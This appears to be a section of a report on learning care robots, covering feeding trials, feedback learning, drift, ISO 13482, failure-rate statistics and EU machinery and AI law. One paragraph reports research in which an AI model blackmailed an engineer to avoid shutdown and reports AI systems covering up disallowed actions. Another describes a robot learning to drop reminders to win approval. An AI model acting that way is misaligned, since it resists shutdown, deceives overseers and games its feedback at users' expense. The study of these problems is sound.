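In January 2025, two users each ate three meals with the feeding robot over five days: one meal alone, one in front of the television and one in company. Aimee Whitneck has multiple sclerosis and can lean forward to take a bite. Benjamin Howe has a spinal cord injury and needs the robot to put food inside his mouth. An open mouth is the usual signal for a bite, but talking at the table could trigger it, so Howe taught the robot to wait for a mouth that stays open. Whitneck kept the usual signal but had the arm retreat after every bite because it was in a companion's way.

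The robot picked up food in about 89% of its attempts and delivered it in 93%. The researchers had to intervene 18 times, mostly because of faults in the hardware or the web page. Both users said the robot gave them more control and independence than their human caregivers did. Both are co-authors who had worked on the project since 2022, so these results are weak evidence of how well the robot would work for someone new to it.

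An occupational therapist from outside the project tried ten scenarios and preferred the personalised robot in all of them. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) says this validates the system's adaptability and safety. The claim about safety is too strong, since one therapist made up all ten scenarios.

The most instructive event began when Whitneck asked to use a button to signal the end of a sip, and the language model mistakenly made the change for the fork and the mouth wiper too. The change passed the safety check because a button is just as permissible after a bite as after a sip. The robot's summary mentioned all the tools, and after some questions Whitneck corrected the mistake with a more exact request. The correction depended on a user who could read the summary, notice the error and keep trying.

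The fixed limits caused some trouble. Whitneck set one timer to 100 seconds, found it too short for a conversation and wanted it much longer next time. If that timer had the same upper limit as the one for picking up food, only the designers could have made it longer. Jenamani and colleagues also write that the robot may use only the silicone fork when it stops outside the mouth, but Whitneck ate that way with a metal one. They presumably meant this rule to apply to feeding inside the mouth.

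### What approval leaves out

The reward in the gym recorded whether the instructor accepted an action, not whether the action was good for the runner. It is reasonable to treat these as the same when the instructor is kind and skilled, as this one seems to have been. But an instructor who liked to push tired people too hard would have trained a robot to do the same, and that robot would have matched his choices just as closely.

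The user's approval can miss other risks. One person whom Jenamani and colleagues consulted wanted the robot to move as fast as it could until it neared the head. Another had a tracheostomy, a breathing tube in the neck, and had to eat slowly. The safety check, as they describe it, compares a setting with the permitted range without considering who the user is. If the second person got impatient and asked for the highest permitted speed, the robot would speed up, and the person would be more likely to choke despite being satisfied with the setting.

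A robot that learned from people's reactions might do worse. Suppose Robbie, the robot in New Hampshire, lost a point whenever Brian told it to go away. It would risk losing a point each time it reminded him about medicine but not when it stayed silent, so it would learn to stop reminding him. Brian would find the robot much more agreeable, and the harm might appear only weeks later, when nothing connected it to the missing reminders.

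Disapproval can mislead in the same way. Louis, the man who often falls in the ACCOMPANY story, would disapprove of a call that most participants thought the robot should eventually make. When Brenda would approve of a call that Brian has refused, feedback doesn't determine whose reward the robot should count, so the designers have to decide that before it learns anything.

### One morning in fifty

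Learning in use can also go wrong even when the teacher is good and the feedback is honest. Suppose a care-home robot uses the gym robot's method to learn whether to walk into a resident's room or to knock and wait. The resident is nearly always dressed and pleased to see it, but on one morning in 50 she is undressed when it arrives.

If each morning is independent of the others, the chance that the robot has not encountered this case after 30 mornings is 0.98 to the 30th power, or 55%. It takes 149 mornings, about five months, for the chance to fall below 5%. By then the robot has a long record of welcome visits, so when the case first comes up, it walks in and learns only after it has intruded.

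A better sensor would not necessarily prevent this. Suppose one of the robot's 20 readings shows whether she has opened her wardrobe to get her clothes. On the first undressed morning, that reading changes from 1 to 0 and everything else matches an earlier day. The average squared difference is one twentieth:

| Morning | Closest earlier visit | Similarity | Score for walking in |
|---|---|---|---|
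| Dressed, as usual | Identical, and she welcomed it | 1 | 1 |
| First time undressed | One reading differs, and she welcomed it | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Undressed again, otherwise the same | Identical, and someone recorded a refusal | 1 | −1 |

The method gives the wardrobe reading no more weight than any other, so the one fact that matters barely lowers the score. A single correction is enough to change the score completely, but it comes after the robot has intruded. If no reading reflects whether she is dressed, the robot cannot tell which mornings the correction applies to.

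A rule to knock and wait protects her from the first morning on. Whoever writes it doesn't have to think of nakedness, because knocking also protects a resident who is crying or on the phone. The drawback is 49 unnecessary knocks. The example somewhat weakens the foresight claim, because a broad, cautious rule can cover situations nobody predicted.

Designers can also find rare cases by combining evidence from many homes. In a trial with 20 such residents over 30 mornings, the case would come up about 12 times on average, and the designers could then write a rule for everyone. But each time, the robot would intrude on the resident unless someone stopped it at the door. The trial also wouldn't reveal a problem peculiar to one person, such as a resident who panics when she hears a particular tune. A robot could learn about that only from her or from someone who knows her.

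### The case for learning on the job

The most obvious reason to let a robot adapt is to fit it to the person using it. Of the people Jenamani and colleagues consulted, one wanted the robot to choose the bites when other people were present. Another said that pressing a switch and waiting for something to happen felt like losing control. A third pointed out that their abilities might change as their disease progressed.

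The same person can also need different things in different company. In *WAFFLE* (2025), 15 participants judged the timing of three feeding methods. One offered food at regular intervals, one waited for an open mouth, and one used wearable sensors to start when chewing died down. The number who found the timing appropriate was:

| Method | Eating alone | Eating in company |
|---|---|---|
| Regular intervals | 8 | 13 |
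| Open mouth | 15 | 11 |
| Wearable sensors | 15 | 13 |

A robot that offered a bite whenever the diner opened their mouth would have pleased everyone in a test with people eating alone, then annoyed some of them at a dinner party. But when people ate in company, a simple timer did as well as the sensors. The robot has to suit the context, and a setting for each kind of meal might achieve that without any learning. FEAST adapted mostly in this way, through requests that changed its settings.

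The gym study better supports learning in use because it involved tacit skill, which people can exercise but not fully describe. The instructor couldn't write a rule for when to tell a joke, but he could show the robot, one runner at a time. He kept notes such as "push her" and adjusted his choices as he got to know people. One runner later said that the robot had got better at telling people to slow down when they were really tired. The therapist who doubted that a robot could judge when to say another two sentences to a reluctant resident was talking about the same kind of skill.

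The argument from habituation, which dates back to Aristotle, goes further. It holds that people become good by practising good conduct until it is a habit, and that no set of instructions can replace the practice. In *Care Norms and Carebots*, Respess (2026) applies a similar view to robots, arguing that the norms of good care emerge from particular relationships. To respond well, a robot would need conditioning like the continuous bodily experience through which people learn, and it would have to join human carers as an apprentice. He doubts this would work, because empathy involves acknowledging that both people are vulnerable, and an apprenticeship doesn't guarantee that a robot could ever care well.

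This fits the relationship claim, but a human apprentice starts with some knowledge of how to treat people. A new care assistant has known since childhood not to walk in on people who are undressed, so she doesn't need a resident to teach her. A robot's designers must supply such knowledge somehow. Apprentices also pick up the bad habits of their workplace, and a robot that learns on a ward where everybody enters without knocking will learn to do that too.

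Language models are trained on a great deal of writing about how people behave, which may partly make up for this, and they now run parts of some robots, including FEAST. It is less clear whether good conduct learned in one situation carries over to others. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this on an older version of Anthropic's model Claude, using fictional dilemmas in which it could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI behaved well reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the answers also explained the ethical reasons, misconduct fell to about 3%. Training the model to advise people about their own dilemmas worked as well with far less data, and the improvement carried over better to a broader audit. However, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026)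 reports that Claude and other AI systems have still misbehaved in notable ways, including cyber exploits against real people and systems and attempts to cover up disallowed actions. He also warns that more capable models may do more of their thinking without writing it down, which would make their written reasoning a weaker check. None of this research tested robots in homes, but it suggests that someone who stops a language-model robot at the bedroom door should also tell it why, and that a tester should then check how it behaves at the bathroom, where nobody has corrected it.

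### Consent and drift

Whitneck and Howe chose to have the robot in their homes, knew it could change, and could stop it with a button. The other people Jenamani and colleagues consulted had mainly physical conditions and were 62 or younger. Neither their study nor the gym study shows how learning in use would work for someone with dementia.

Such a person may agree to a robot that learns from her and forget a few days later that it does. Whitneck and Howe themselves often forgot the robot's settings over a few days, or what gesture it was waiting for. A relative can consent to a trial on the person's behalf, but can't consent to each mistake without being there. The person may also never benefit from those mistakes, because her needs may have changed by the time the robot has learned from them.

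In the gym study, nobody told the runners when the robot first began to work autonomously. This kept the comparison fair, and a university ethics committee had approved the study. The instructor was still there, and the runners could have discussed the change with him afterwards. Withholding this information would be much harder to justify in a home where the person cannot follow an explanation. At the very least, a robot there should treat the person turning away or pushing it away as a reason to stop, and its designers should set that response before it starts learning.

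Learning can also change a robot gradually until it does something nobody would have approved at the outset. This drift is more likely when staff are busy. The gym robot stored a reward of 0 when the instructor didn't respond, so his silence never counted as praise. If it had stored 1, it would have learned to repeat actions he was simply too busy to refuse. Testers can watch for drift by giving the robot the same few hundred recorded situations every month and comparing its choices, although this won't reveal drift in situations that aren't in the recordings.

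### Teaching under supervision

Supervision answers some of these worries. If a nurse must approve each suggestion before the robot acts, then on the first morning she will refuse to let it enter a bedroom without knocking, because she always knocks. The robot thus learns to knock from a habit the nurse formed over many years in other rooms, without first walking in on an undressed resident.

*LEADOR* (2021) argues that such teaching should happen live, in the place where the robot will work. Experts who only supply data for later training don't learn what the robot can and can't do, so they will struggle to judge how it will behave without them. A nurse who has seen the robot mistake a coat on a chair for a person, for example, will know not to rely on it to check that a resident is up.

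However, the gym robot went ahead whenever the instructor didn't answer in time. That is tolerable for a remark about the minutes remaining, but a robot at a bedroom door should wait until someone answers. Designers could require an answer before any action that might hurt or humiliate a person, and let the robot go ahead without one for small talk.

It is also hard to know when to stop supervising. If the nurse approves of the robot walking in because this resident likes company, there is still a 55% chance after a month of faultless visits that the difficult morning has not come up. She can stage such a morning, with a colleague in a dressing gown playing the resident, and correct the robot then. But she can only stage a case she has thought of, so rehearsal is limited by her foresight, just as writing a rule is.

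A robot can stop learning when its teaching ends. Winkle and colleagues collected training data only in supervised sessions, so what the robot had learned did not change while it worked alone. Testers could examine that version before it worked with anyone else. Limiting what the robot may learn, as FEAST limits what users may change, would make testing easier. If FEAST's waiting time is set in whole seconds, the three settings described for picking up food allow only 576 combinations. With similar limits, a nurse could teach a robot when a resident likes to talk, while a fixed rule made it knock.

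Each runner who finished had at least 13 supervised sessions before two to four autonomous ones, which is a lot of teaching for a care home that wants a robot because it is short of staff. Respess insists that the norms must come from frontline caregivers, but adds that they have no obligation to train their possible replacements. A home that asks a nurse to teach a robot part of her job should therefore give her the hours to do it and let her refuse.

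## ISO 13482 and the limits of testing before sale

Before a nurse can teach a robot anything, the care home has to buy it, and the home will want evidence that it is safe. The main international safety standard for such robots is ISO 13482, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The current edition, ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), covers three types of personal care robot. Mobile servant robots move around to fetch things or exchange information, as Robbie does in New Hampshire. Physical assistant robots, such as non-medical exoskeletons, supplement a person's own abilities. Person carrier robots transport people.

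*A guide to the British Standard for personal care robots*, a consumer leaflet from the British standards body BSI, explains that a company breaks no law by ignoring the standard, though a court could use it as a benchmark after a serious accident.

### What a manufacturer has to do

The standard treats safety as a matter of risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. A manufacturer who follows it works through these steps:

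1. Identify the hazards. The standard lists typical ones, from batteries to collisions, but the manufacturer also has to look for hazards peculiar to each design, including those from misuse that people could reasonably foresee.
2. Estimate the risk from each hazard.
3. Reduce the risk, through the design itself or through protective measures such as a sensor that stops the robot when somebody steps in front of it.
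4. Evaluate the remaining risk and prove that it is acceptable.
5. Tell users what they need to know, in warnings, labels and a manual.

Suppose Robbie might reverse into Brenda's wheelchair. Robbie's maker could limit its speed, add a rear sensor, measure its stopping distance, and warn of the danger in the manual. Another laboratory could repeat the measurement and should get much the same result.

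ISO 13482 leaves much to the manufacturer's judgement. Whether a risk is acceptable depends on the robot's application and intended use. ISO noted in 2014 that no exhaustive, internationally recognised data existed on pain and injury from collisions, so manufacturers had to find and justify their own figures.

The standard requires manufacturers to consider how uncertain a robot's decisions are and what hazards could follow from a wrong one. BSI's leaflet gives the example of a robot that carries people, which should make sure that its passenger is properly seated before it sets off. Nobody would dispute that, but people disagree about which decision is wrong when Brian refuses his medicine. The standard offers little help here because it builds on ISO 12100, a general machinery standard that defines harm as physical injury or damage to health. That definition includes a dangerous missed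 dose but excludes Brian's humiliation at having a robot report him to his wife, unless it is bad enough to affect his health.

BSI's leaflet confirms that the standard does not cover ethical issues. It also excludes medical devices, which matters because care often includes treatment. The rehabilitation robot that reads patients' glucose trends might count as a medical device, depending on what its maker sells it for.

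"Validation" has a narrower meaning in ISO 13482 than it has had so far in this report. ISO defines it as confirming with objective evidence that the robot meets the requirements for a specific intended use. A manufacturer could therefore validate a robot for medicine reminders without learning from any patient when the reminders should stop.

### The revision

ISO is revising the standard, mainly for practical reasons. According to *ISO/PWI 13482*, BSI's summary of the proposal, ISO wrote the 2014 edition when few service robots were in use. That edition took too little account of the differences between types of robot and did not fully reflect which parts manufacturers could buy.

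ISO's *Robotics* (2024), a draft that national standards bodies voted on, extends the standard from personal care robots to service robots in general, including professional ones. It drops the clauses on person carriers, covers wearable robots in more detail, and adds clauses on cybersecurity, data protection and robots that use lifts. The data protection clauses may benefit residents whose robots have cameras. The draft has separate sections on mental stress and autonomous decisions, but no heading mentions ethics, and medical devices are still outside its scope.

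ISO registered the final draft of *Robotics* for formal approval on 24 July 2025, according to its catalogue. In mid-2026, ISO still listed that draft as in the approval phase and the 2014 edition as current but due for revision.

### Lee's criticism

Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, thinks the revision leaves the hardest problem unsolved. In *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (IEEE Spectrum, 2026), he argues that safety "emerges from the relationship" and is not a fixed property of the machine, because a robot changes what a person does, and the person then changes what the robot perceives and does next.

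Suppose a robot always stops when a resident comes close, and it passes every stopping test in the laboratory. Over a few weeks, a woman who is unsteady on her feet learns that it will stop and starts leaning on it. One day it drives off and she falls. Both were behaving as they usually did, but the laboratory had tested the robot only with people who did not lean on it.

Lee accepts that ISO's guidance acknowledges hazards such as unpredictable behaviour and incorrect decisions, but objects that it contains no binding criteria, test methods or means of enforcement for hazards arising between person and robot. Test methods do exist, but they are not binding. BSI's *Robotics application of ISO 13482 safety related test methods* describes a companion report that includes tests of the reliability of autonomous decisions, but these are guidelines, and the manufacturer decides which ones to run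 and with what settings. Most of the methods in that report, which ISO (2020) published, are physical, such as measuring how far from an obstacle the robot stops.

Lee's claim about relationships is weaker than the one care ethics makes. If people and robots affect each other, testing is harder and takes longer, but researchers can still watch them together for three months and count the falls. There is a right answer about whether the woman fell, but it is much less clear that there is one about whether Robbie should have called Brenda.

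Lee asks whose gait and whose idea of acceptable risk should set the baseline. He argues that a committee can't avoid choosing, and that the working groups do not systematically represent older adults. BSI's leaflet mentions consumer representatives among those who developed the 2014 standard, but they were not necessarily frail. A footnote in the 2014 edition supports Lee. It directs manufacturers who use general standards to consider whether the figures for how fast parts of the body approach a machine suit their users, "especially for elderly people and children". The 2024 draft has the same footnote, so each manufacturer still has to work out whether the figures fit an 85-year-old.

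An IEEE study group of more than 60 people also listed guidelines for human-robot interaction among the standards humanoid robots still need, according to The Robot Report. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrated on physical safety, with less work on standards and on social and ethical questions.

### Standards for ethical design

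BS 8611:2023, a British guide, applies risk assessment to ethics. It defines an ethical hazard as a potential source of ethical harm, such as deception, loss of privacy or over-reliance on the robot. Designers look for these hazards, judge the risks and reduce them, much as they would with a physical hazard such as a sharp edge. As a guide, it contains recommendations rather than requirements that a robot could meet or fail to meet.

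IEEE 7000-2021, from the engineers' association IEEE, sets out a process for design teams. They study where and how people will use the system, find out and rank what the people affected value, turn those values into requirements, and design the system to manage risks to those values. They also keep a record so that others can trace each requirement back to its reasons. The process is much like the values hierarchy that Umbrello and colleagues used for their exercise robot.

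An auditor can check that a team did all this, but that doesn't show the robot behaves well. Two teams could follow the same process with different families and reach opposite requirements about calling Brenda. A careful process can also produce a mistake. ALMI's first fall rule could leave an unconscious person without help, and an auditor would not have found that fault even in a perfect record of the stakeholders' meetings.

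### What a clean run of trials can show

Testers can also have the robot repeat a task many times and count its failures. If it never fails, they can't conclude that its failure rate is zero, but they can work out how high the rate might plausibly be.

Suppose the robot fails each trial with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

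(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. The approximation is too high when n is very small, so the first row below uses the exact formula.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 750 | 0.4% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

The first row applies to the New Hampshire robot, which correctly raised the alarm twice when a person at risk of falling tried to get out of bed. If those were the only two attempts, the robot could still be one that misses three in four. The second row applies to the rehabilitation robot, whose rules were tested 750 times without a failure, but the bound holds only for simulated conditions like those in the tests.

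Showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. A robot that gives five reminders a day would need more than 16 years to complete them in one home, or 60 days in 100 homes. If exactly one trial fails, the total needed rises to about 47,000.

Whether a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is good enough depends on the task. Most people could tolerate a reminder that fails that often. But a nursing home that lifts 40 residents twice a day makes 29,200 lifts a year, so a robot that dropped someone once every 10,000 lifts would drop about three residents a year.

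Trials in the same home may not be independent either. A robot that can't understand someone whose speech has changed after a stroke will fail repeatedly in that person's home and never in the next. For a fault like this, each home counts as one trial. If the robot worked perfectly in all 100 homes, it could still fail in up to 3% of other homes, however many reminders it had given. The 100 homes also have to resemble the homes where the robot will be used. A trial that recruits only couples, as the New Hampshire home trials did, provides little evidence about people who live alone.

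Trials can also miss rare events. If the smoke alarm never sounded during the 30,000 reminders, the trials provide no direct evidence about what the robot does in a fire. Formal checking of the kind used on ALMI can cover combinations of events that never came up during trials, but only in a model of the robot.

### When the robot changes, or doesn't repeat itself

A learning update can void the evidence from all these trials, because they tested the robot as it was before the update. If a robot updates itself every night and gives five reminders a day, its current version never has more than five clean trials, which are consistent with a failure rate of up to 45%.

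Discarding all the earlier evidence would usually be too strict. If learning can change only the times at which the robot starts conversations, trials of how it lifts people should still count, as long as the update doesn't affect any software that lifting depends on. But someone has to show that this holds for each kind of update, which is much easier if the designers have limited what the robot can learn.

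Robots that run on general-purpose AI models may be unreliable even when nobody updates them, because a model can handle a situation correctly once and get it wrong when it is repeated. Testers should therefore try each situation more than once.

Suppose a robot has a 97% chance of responding properly each time Brian refuses a pill, and each response is independent. It would probably pass a single test. If he refused once a day, it would have an 81% chance of getting through a week without a mistake and a 40% chance of getting through 30 days.

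Testers would also have to decide which forms of refusal to try. "I don't want it", "later" and a turned head can all be refusals, and a robot might handle the first correctly every time and ignore the third. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that robots using foundation models need forms of safety beyond physical limits, because they combine open-ended reasoning about meaning with physical action. A speed limit, for example, won't help if the robot has misunderstood what Brian wants.

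### Assurance cases

Someone deciding whether to leave Brian alone with Robbie has to combine very different kinds of evidence, including stopping distances, recorded speech and a conversation with Brenda. An assurance case is a structured argument for combining them. It divides a main claim into smaller claims and gives the evidence for each, along with the assumptions the evidence depends on.

The main claim for Robbie might be that it is safe and acceptable to leave it with Brian for two hours. Part of the case could look like this:

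| Smaller claim | Evidence before Brenda relies on it | What would reopen the question |
|---|---|---|
| Robbie won't knock Brian over | Measured stopping distances | He starts using a walking frame |
| It recognises a refusal | Tests on recordings of many people refusing | His speech changes, or the speech software does |
| It can reach Brenda | Test calls from the apartment | A weekly test call fails |
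| It should call her if he refuses critical medicine | What both of them agreed at set-up | Either of them objects |

The last row is the only one for which no laboratory could supply the evidence. An assurance case does not fill that gap, but it makes it easy to see. Without the case, a buyer might look at 30,000 successful calls and assume that somebody had also settled whether Robbie should be making them.

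To keep the case current, a team can attach a check to each assumption. Robbie might make the weekly test call by itself, while a nurse asks Brian every few months whether he still accepts the arrangement. If a check fails, the claim that depends on that assumption lapses, and Robbie returns to a more limited role, perhaps working only when Brenda is at home, until someone supplies new evidence. After a learning update, the team would reopen only the claims that the update could affect.

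This only works if somebody reads the results and has the authority to restrict the robot. A manufacturer who writes the case also wants to sell the robot and will naturally look for evidence in its favour, so an outside reviewer should try to find the assumption that fails.

### Mistakes that people can recover from

How much evidence a robot needs also depends on what happens after it makes a mistake. In *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care*, Liu and Liu (2026) argue that a robot must be competent to act on its own, but that how much it may do should also depend on whether people could recover from its plausible failures. Using the example of repositioning a patient, they consider whether someone can detect the failure, interrupt it, and reverse it or treat its effects, and whether the harm stays within bounds. If the robot fails these criteria, the hospital should restrict what it does,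 have it redesigned or refuse to authorise it.

Liu and Liu write about bodily harm, but their approach also suits the robot at the bedroom door. If the robot walks in on a resident who is undressed, nobody can undo it. Under their criteria, a record of welcome visits, however long, would not be enough to justify letting it enter without knocking. A hospital or care home can reach that decision without knowing the failure rate, which is useful when the failure is too rare to measure, but it must still have foreseen the failure. Liu and Liu say that their framework still needs empirical validation.

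Other proposals spread the checks over several stages. *Virtual Reality–Enabled Physical AI Training for Supportive Nursing Robotics* requires the robot to pass them before it has any contact with patients. The robot learns from nurses in a simulation of the place where it will work, and must do well on outcomes that matter in nursing.

*Researchers Propose Six-Gate Safety Framework for Autonomous Healthcare Robots* (Nandi, 2026) describes a proposal in the journal *npj Health Systems* whose checks continue throughout a robot's life. The framework is meant for robots that run on general-purpose models, in which a software fault or a cyberattack can cause physical harm. It requires encryption, access controls and activity logs. Testers also try to trick the model with misleading text, images and sounds, and filters must assess the meaning of what the robot receives rather than just block certain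 words. For example, a tester might pose as a visitor and tell Robbie that Brenda has cancelled the afternoon pills.

The six-gates paper acknowledges that robots with substantial independent clinical roles are not yet in routine use. Its clearest medical example is SRT-H, which carried out two stages of gallbladder removal by itself on eight pig gallbladders outside the body. Even if all eight operations were faultless, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate would be 31%.

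Continuing the checks after sale is clearly better than testing once, especially for a robot that learns. But a care home has to be able to manage without the robot whenever it fails a check. If the home has cut its night staff because the robot was doing well, the manager will be under pressure to keep using it despite the failure.

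## European machinery and AI law on robots that keep learning

ISO 13482 is voluntary, but manufacturers must meet EU product law to sell a care robot in the European Union. Two EU laws deal with machines that keep learning after sale. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, covers most powered machines with moving parts. It applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive. The AI Act of 2024 puts most of its duties on the makers of systems it classes as high-risk.

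Both laws adopt a similar compromise. Before sale, the manufacturer sets limits on how far the robot's behaviour may change and shows that the robot is safe within them. The manufacturer then needs no new approval for what the robot learns within those limits.

### Machines with self-evolving behaviour

The Machinery Regulation has special rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour", but its definitions do not include the phrase. A robot that changes its own settings while working in a resident's room surely qualifies. It is less clear whether a neural network qualifies if the manufacturer trained and froze it before sale.

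Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, an outside body must assess six higher-risk categories, two of which involve machine learning. One is safety components, sold separately, that use machine learning to ensure a safety function and have self-evolving behaviour. The other is machines with such systems built in, for which the outside body must assess only the learning safety system.

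A safety function carries out a protective measure, and its failure could increase the risk. Suppose a robot learns how firmly to hold a resident's arm, while a separate limiter that never learns cuts the motor at a set force. The limiter performs the safety function, so the robot's learning probably doesn't trigger outside assessment. A robot that learns the maximum safe force for each resident does need outside assessment. This gives manufacturers a reason to build safety systems that don't learn, which is also good engineering.

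The Machinery Regulation does not require an outside assessment of a robot merely because it lifts people. It lists devices for lifting people only if a person could fall more than three metres, which leaves out a robot that moves someone from bed to chair.

Whoever does the assessment, the manufacturer of a self-evolving machine has to meet several requirements:

- Its risk assessment must include hazards that it can foresee, at the time of sale, from the way it intends the machine to evolve.
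- The control system must not let the machine act beyond "its defined task and movement space".
- The control system must prevent any change to settings or rules that could lead to a hazardous situation, whether the machine or an operator makes the change. This also holds during a learning phase.
- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine to keep it safe.
- Software that ensures a safety function must be able to record its safety-related decisions, and the records must last a year.

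The manufacturer defines the task, so its wording affects whether a robot has gone beyond it. A robot that stops knocking before it enters is still within the task if the task is "wake the resident", but not if it is "knock, wait for an answer, then go in and wake the resident". Even then, an authority might not object, because the regulation's requirements generally apply only where the corresponding hazard exists, and the regulation defines a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health.

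The regulation mentions psychological stress in two places. One is a provision on ergonomics, which requires the manufacturer to reduce the stress on the operator as far as possible. Where relevant, the manufacturer must also design a self-evolving machine to respond appropriately to people and to tell operators what it is going to do and why. An operator is someone who installs, operates, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves the machine. This includes a nurse who gives the robot instructions, but probably not a resident asleep in bed.

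The other mention, in a section on moving parts, covers stress from interacting with the machine and isn't limited to operators. It could protect a resident from an arm that swings suddenly over her bed. It probably doesn't protect her from being seen undressed, since that distress would have little to do with the arm.

### The AI Act on systems that learn after release

*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the wording after this year's changes. Four provisions matter most for high-risk systems that keep learning.

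Article 15 deals with feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. The provider (the company that puts the system on the market) must eliminate or reduce this risk as far as possible and address any loops that remain. Suppose a robot enters without knocking and the resident is too startled to object. If the robot counts her silence as approval, it will enter that way more often and record more silences as approval. The provider could prevent this by making the robot learn nothing from silence, much as the gym robot did when its instructor failed to respond.

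Article 3 defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment, which checks that a product meets the law. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alter its intended purpose.

Article 43 of the AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. But if a system continues to learn, changes that the provider specified at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. The provider must describe these changes in the technical documentation and explain how it will keep the system compliant as they happen.

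Article 72 requires post-market monitoring. The provider must actively collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life, following a written plan, to check that it still complies.

### When a care robot is high-risk

A care robot can become high-risk through product law or through its use. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain the two conditions for the product route. The AI must be a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and the law must require an outside body to assess that product. For a care robot that counts as machinery, the most likely reason for requiring this assessment is that a learning system ensures a safety function.

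The AI Act's definition of a safety component is wider than the Machinery Regulation's because it also includes AI that is meant for something else but would endanger people if it failed. The Commission's draft guidelines give the example of AI that makes a gas appliance burn more efficiently, where a fault could produce carbon monoxide. The lawyers Ahmadi and Haas (2026) note that the guidelines create no new obligations, but amendments adopted in July 2026 put much the same distinction into the Act.

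The second route to high-risk status is a list of uses, which includes emotion recognition. A robot that infers from a resident's face that she is upset could therefore be high-risk even if it never touches her.

The July amendments also changed which law applies to care robots. The Commission proposed a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025, and the package's final text (Council of the European Union, 2026) moves machinery to a part of the AI Act's annex covering products to which almost none of the Act applies directly. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by the German occupational safety body KAN, describes this as a late amendment that remained contentious for a long time.

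The Commission must now add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation itself. The main dates are:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's duties for the high-risk uses on its list, including emotion recognition |
| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's duties for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices |
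| By 2 August 2028 | The new AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation |

These new requirements must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including the one on feedback loops, and its provisions on quality management, logs, monitoring and serious incidents. The Council of the European Union's text does not list Article 43, which contains the exemption for changes fixed in advance, so the Commission has no duty to carry that exemption over. Manufacturers of ordinary care robots will therefore have to work with the Machinery Regulation's own definition of a substantial modification.

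That definition is much narrower. It covers only changes that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan and that create a new hazard or increase a risk. The change must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve modifying the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or strength. A robot could learn many undesirable behaviours without any of these changes meeting the definition.

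The AI Act will still apply directly to some care robots, including medical devices that need an outside assessment under medical device law and probably robots that recognise emotions. The manufacturer of a small robot for private homes might argue that the robot is a household appliance. The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances if certain other laws on electrical or radio equipment cover them.

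### One robot and three learned changes

Suppose a robot in a care home wakes a resident called Ruth. It knocks, waits for an answer, goes in, and holds her forearm to steady her while she sits up. The manufacturer has declared that the robot may learn a waking time between 6.30 and 9.30 and a grip between 10 and 30 newtons (30 newtons is roughly the weight of a three-kilogram bag), but has declared nothing about knocking.

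After a few months, the robot wakes Ruth at 8.40 instead of 7.30. It has stopped knocking, because she has always told it to come in. It also holds her arm more tightly, because she once slipped. The likely legal results are:

| Learned change | Under the Machinery Regulation | Under the AI Act, if it applies directly |
|---|---|---|
| Wakes her at 8.40 | Within the declared range | Within the declared range |
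| Enters without knocking | Probably no new assessment | Arguably a new assessment |
| Grips harder, up to 30 newtons | Within the declared range | Within the declared range |
| Grips harder than 30 newtons | A fault that the control system should have prevented | Probably a new assessment, and a fault to correct |

The waking time is the easiest case. The European Commission concludes that AI that learns a household's habits to schedule its heating is not a safety component if the worst result is discomfort or a higher bill. Waking Ruth at the wrong time is usually no worse. But if she takes insulin and has to eat by a certain hour, waking her late could endanger her health. The robot's learning would then affect safety, even though the manufacturer sold it as a convenience, and a nurse would need to set a narrower range of waking times for her.

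The largest gap concerns knocking. Under the Machinery Regulation, the manufacturer should consider whether a robot that enters unannounced might hit Ruth with the door or startle her into a fall. If entering unannounced would only embarrass her, there may be no hazard to assess. A change in whether the robot knocks would also not be a substantial modification, since nobody would respond by adding a guard or strengthening the frame.

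Where the AI Act applies directly, the provider must manage risks to fundamental rights, including respect for private life, as well as risks to health. If a robot learns to stop knocking before entering a room and nobody planned for this, the change arguably affects the system's compliance and therefore requires a new assessment. Article 43 would exempt the change if the provider had declared it in advance, but the provider would first have had to defend in writing a robot that might stop knocking, which few would want to do.

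It is uncertain how much of this protection will apply to ordinary care robots in 2028. The Commission has to add "health and safety requirements" to the Machinery Regulation, but these must reflect AI Act requirements that also protect fundamental rights. A narrow reading would leave out Ruth's privacy, while a broader one would require its inclusion because the July amendments call for a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. The Commission could settle this by explicitly including privacy in the new requirements.

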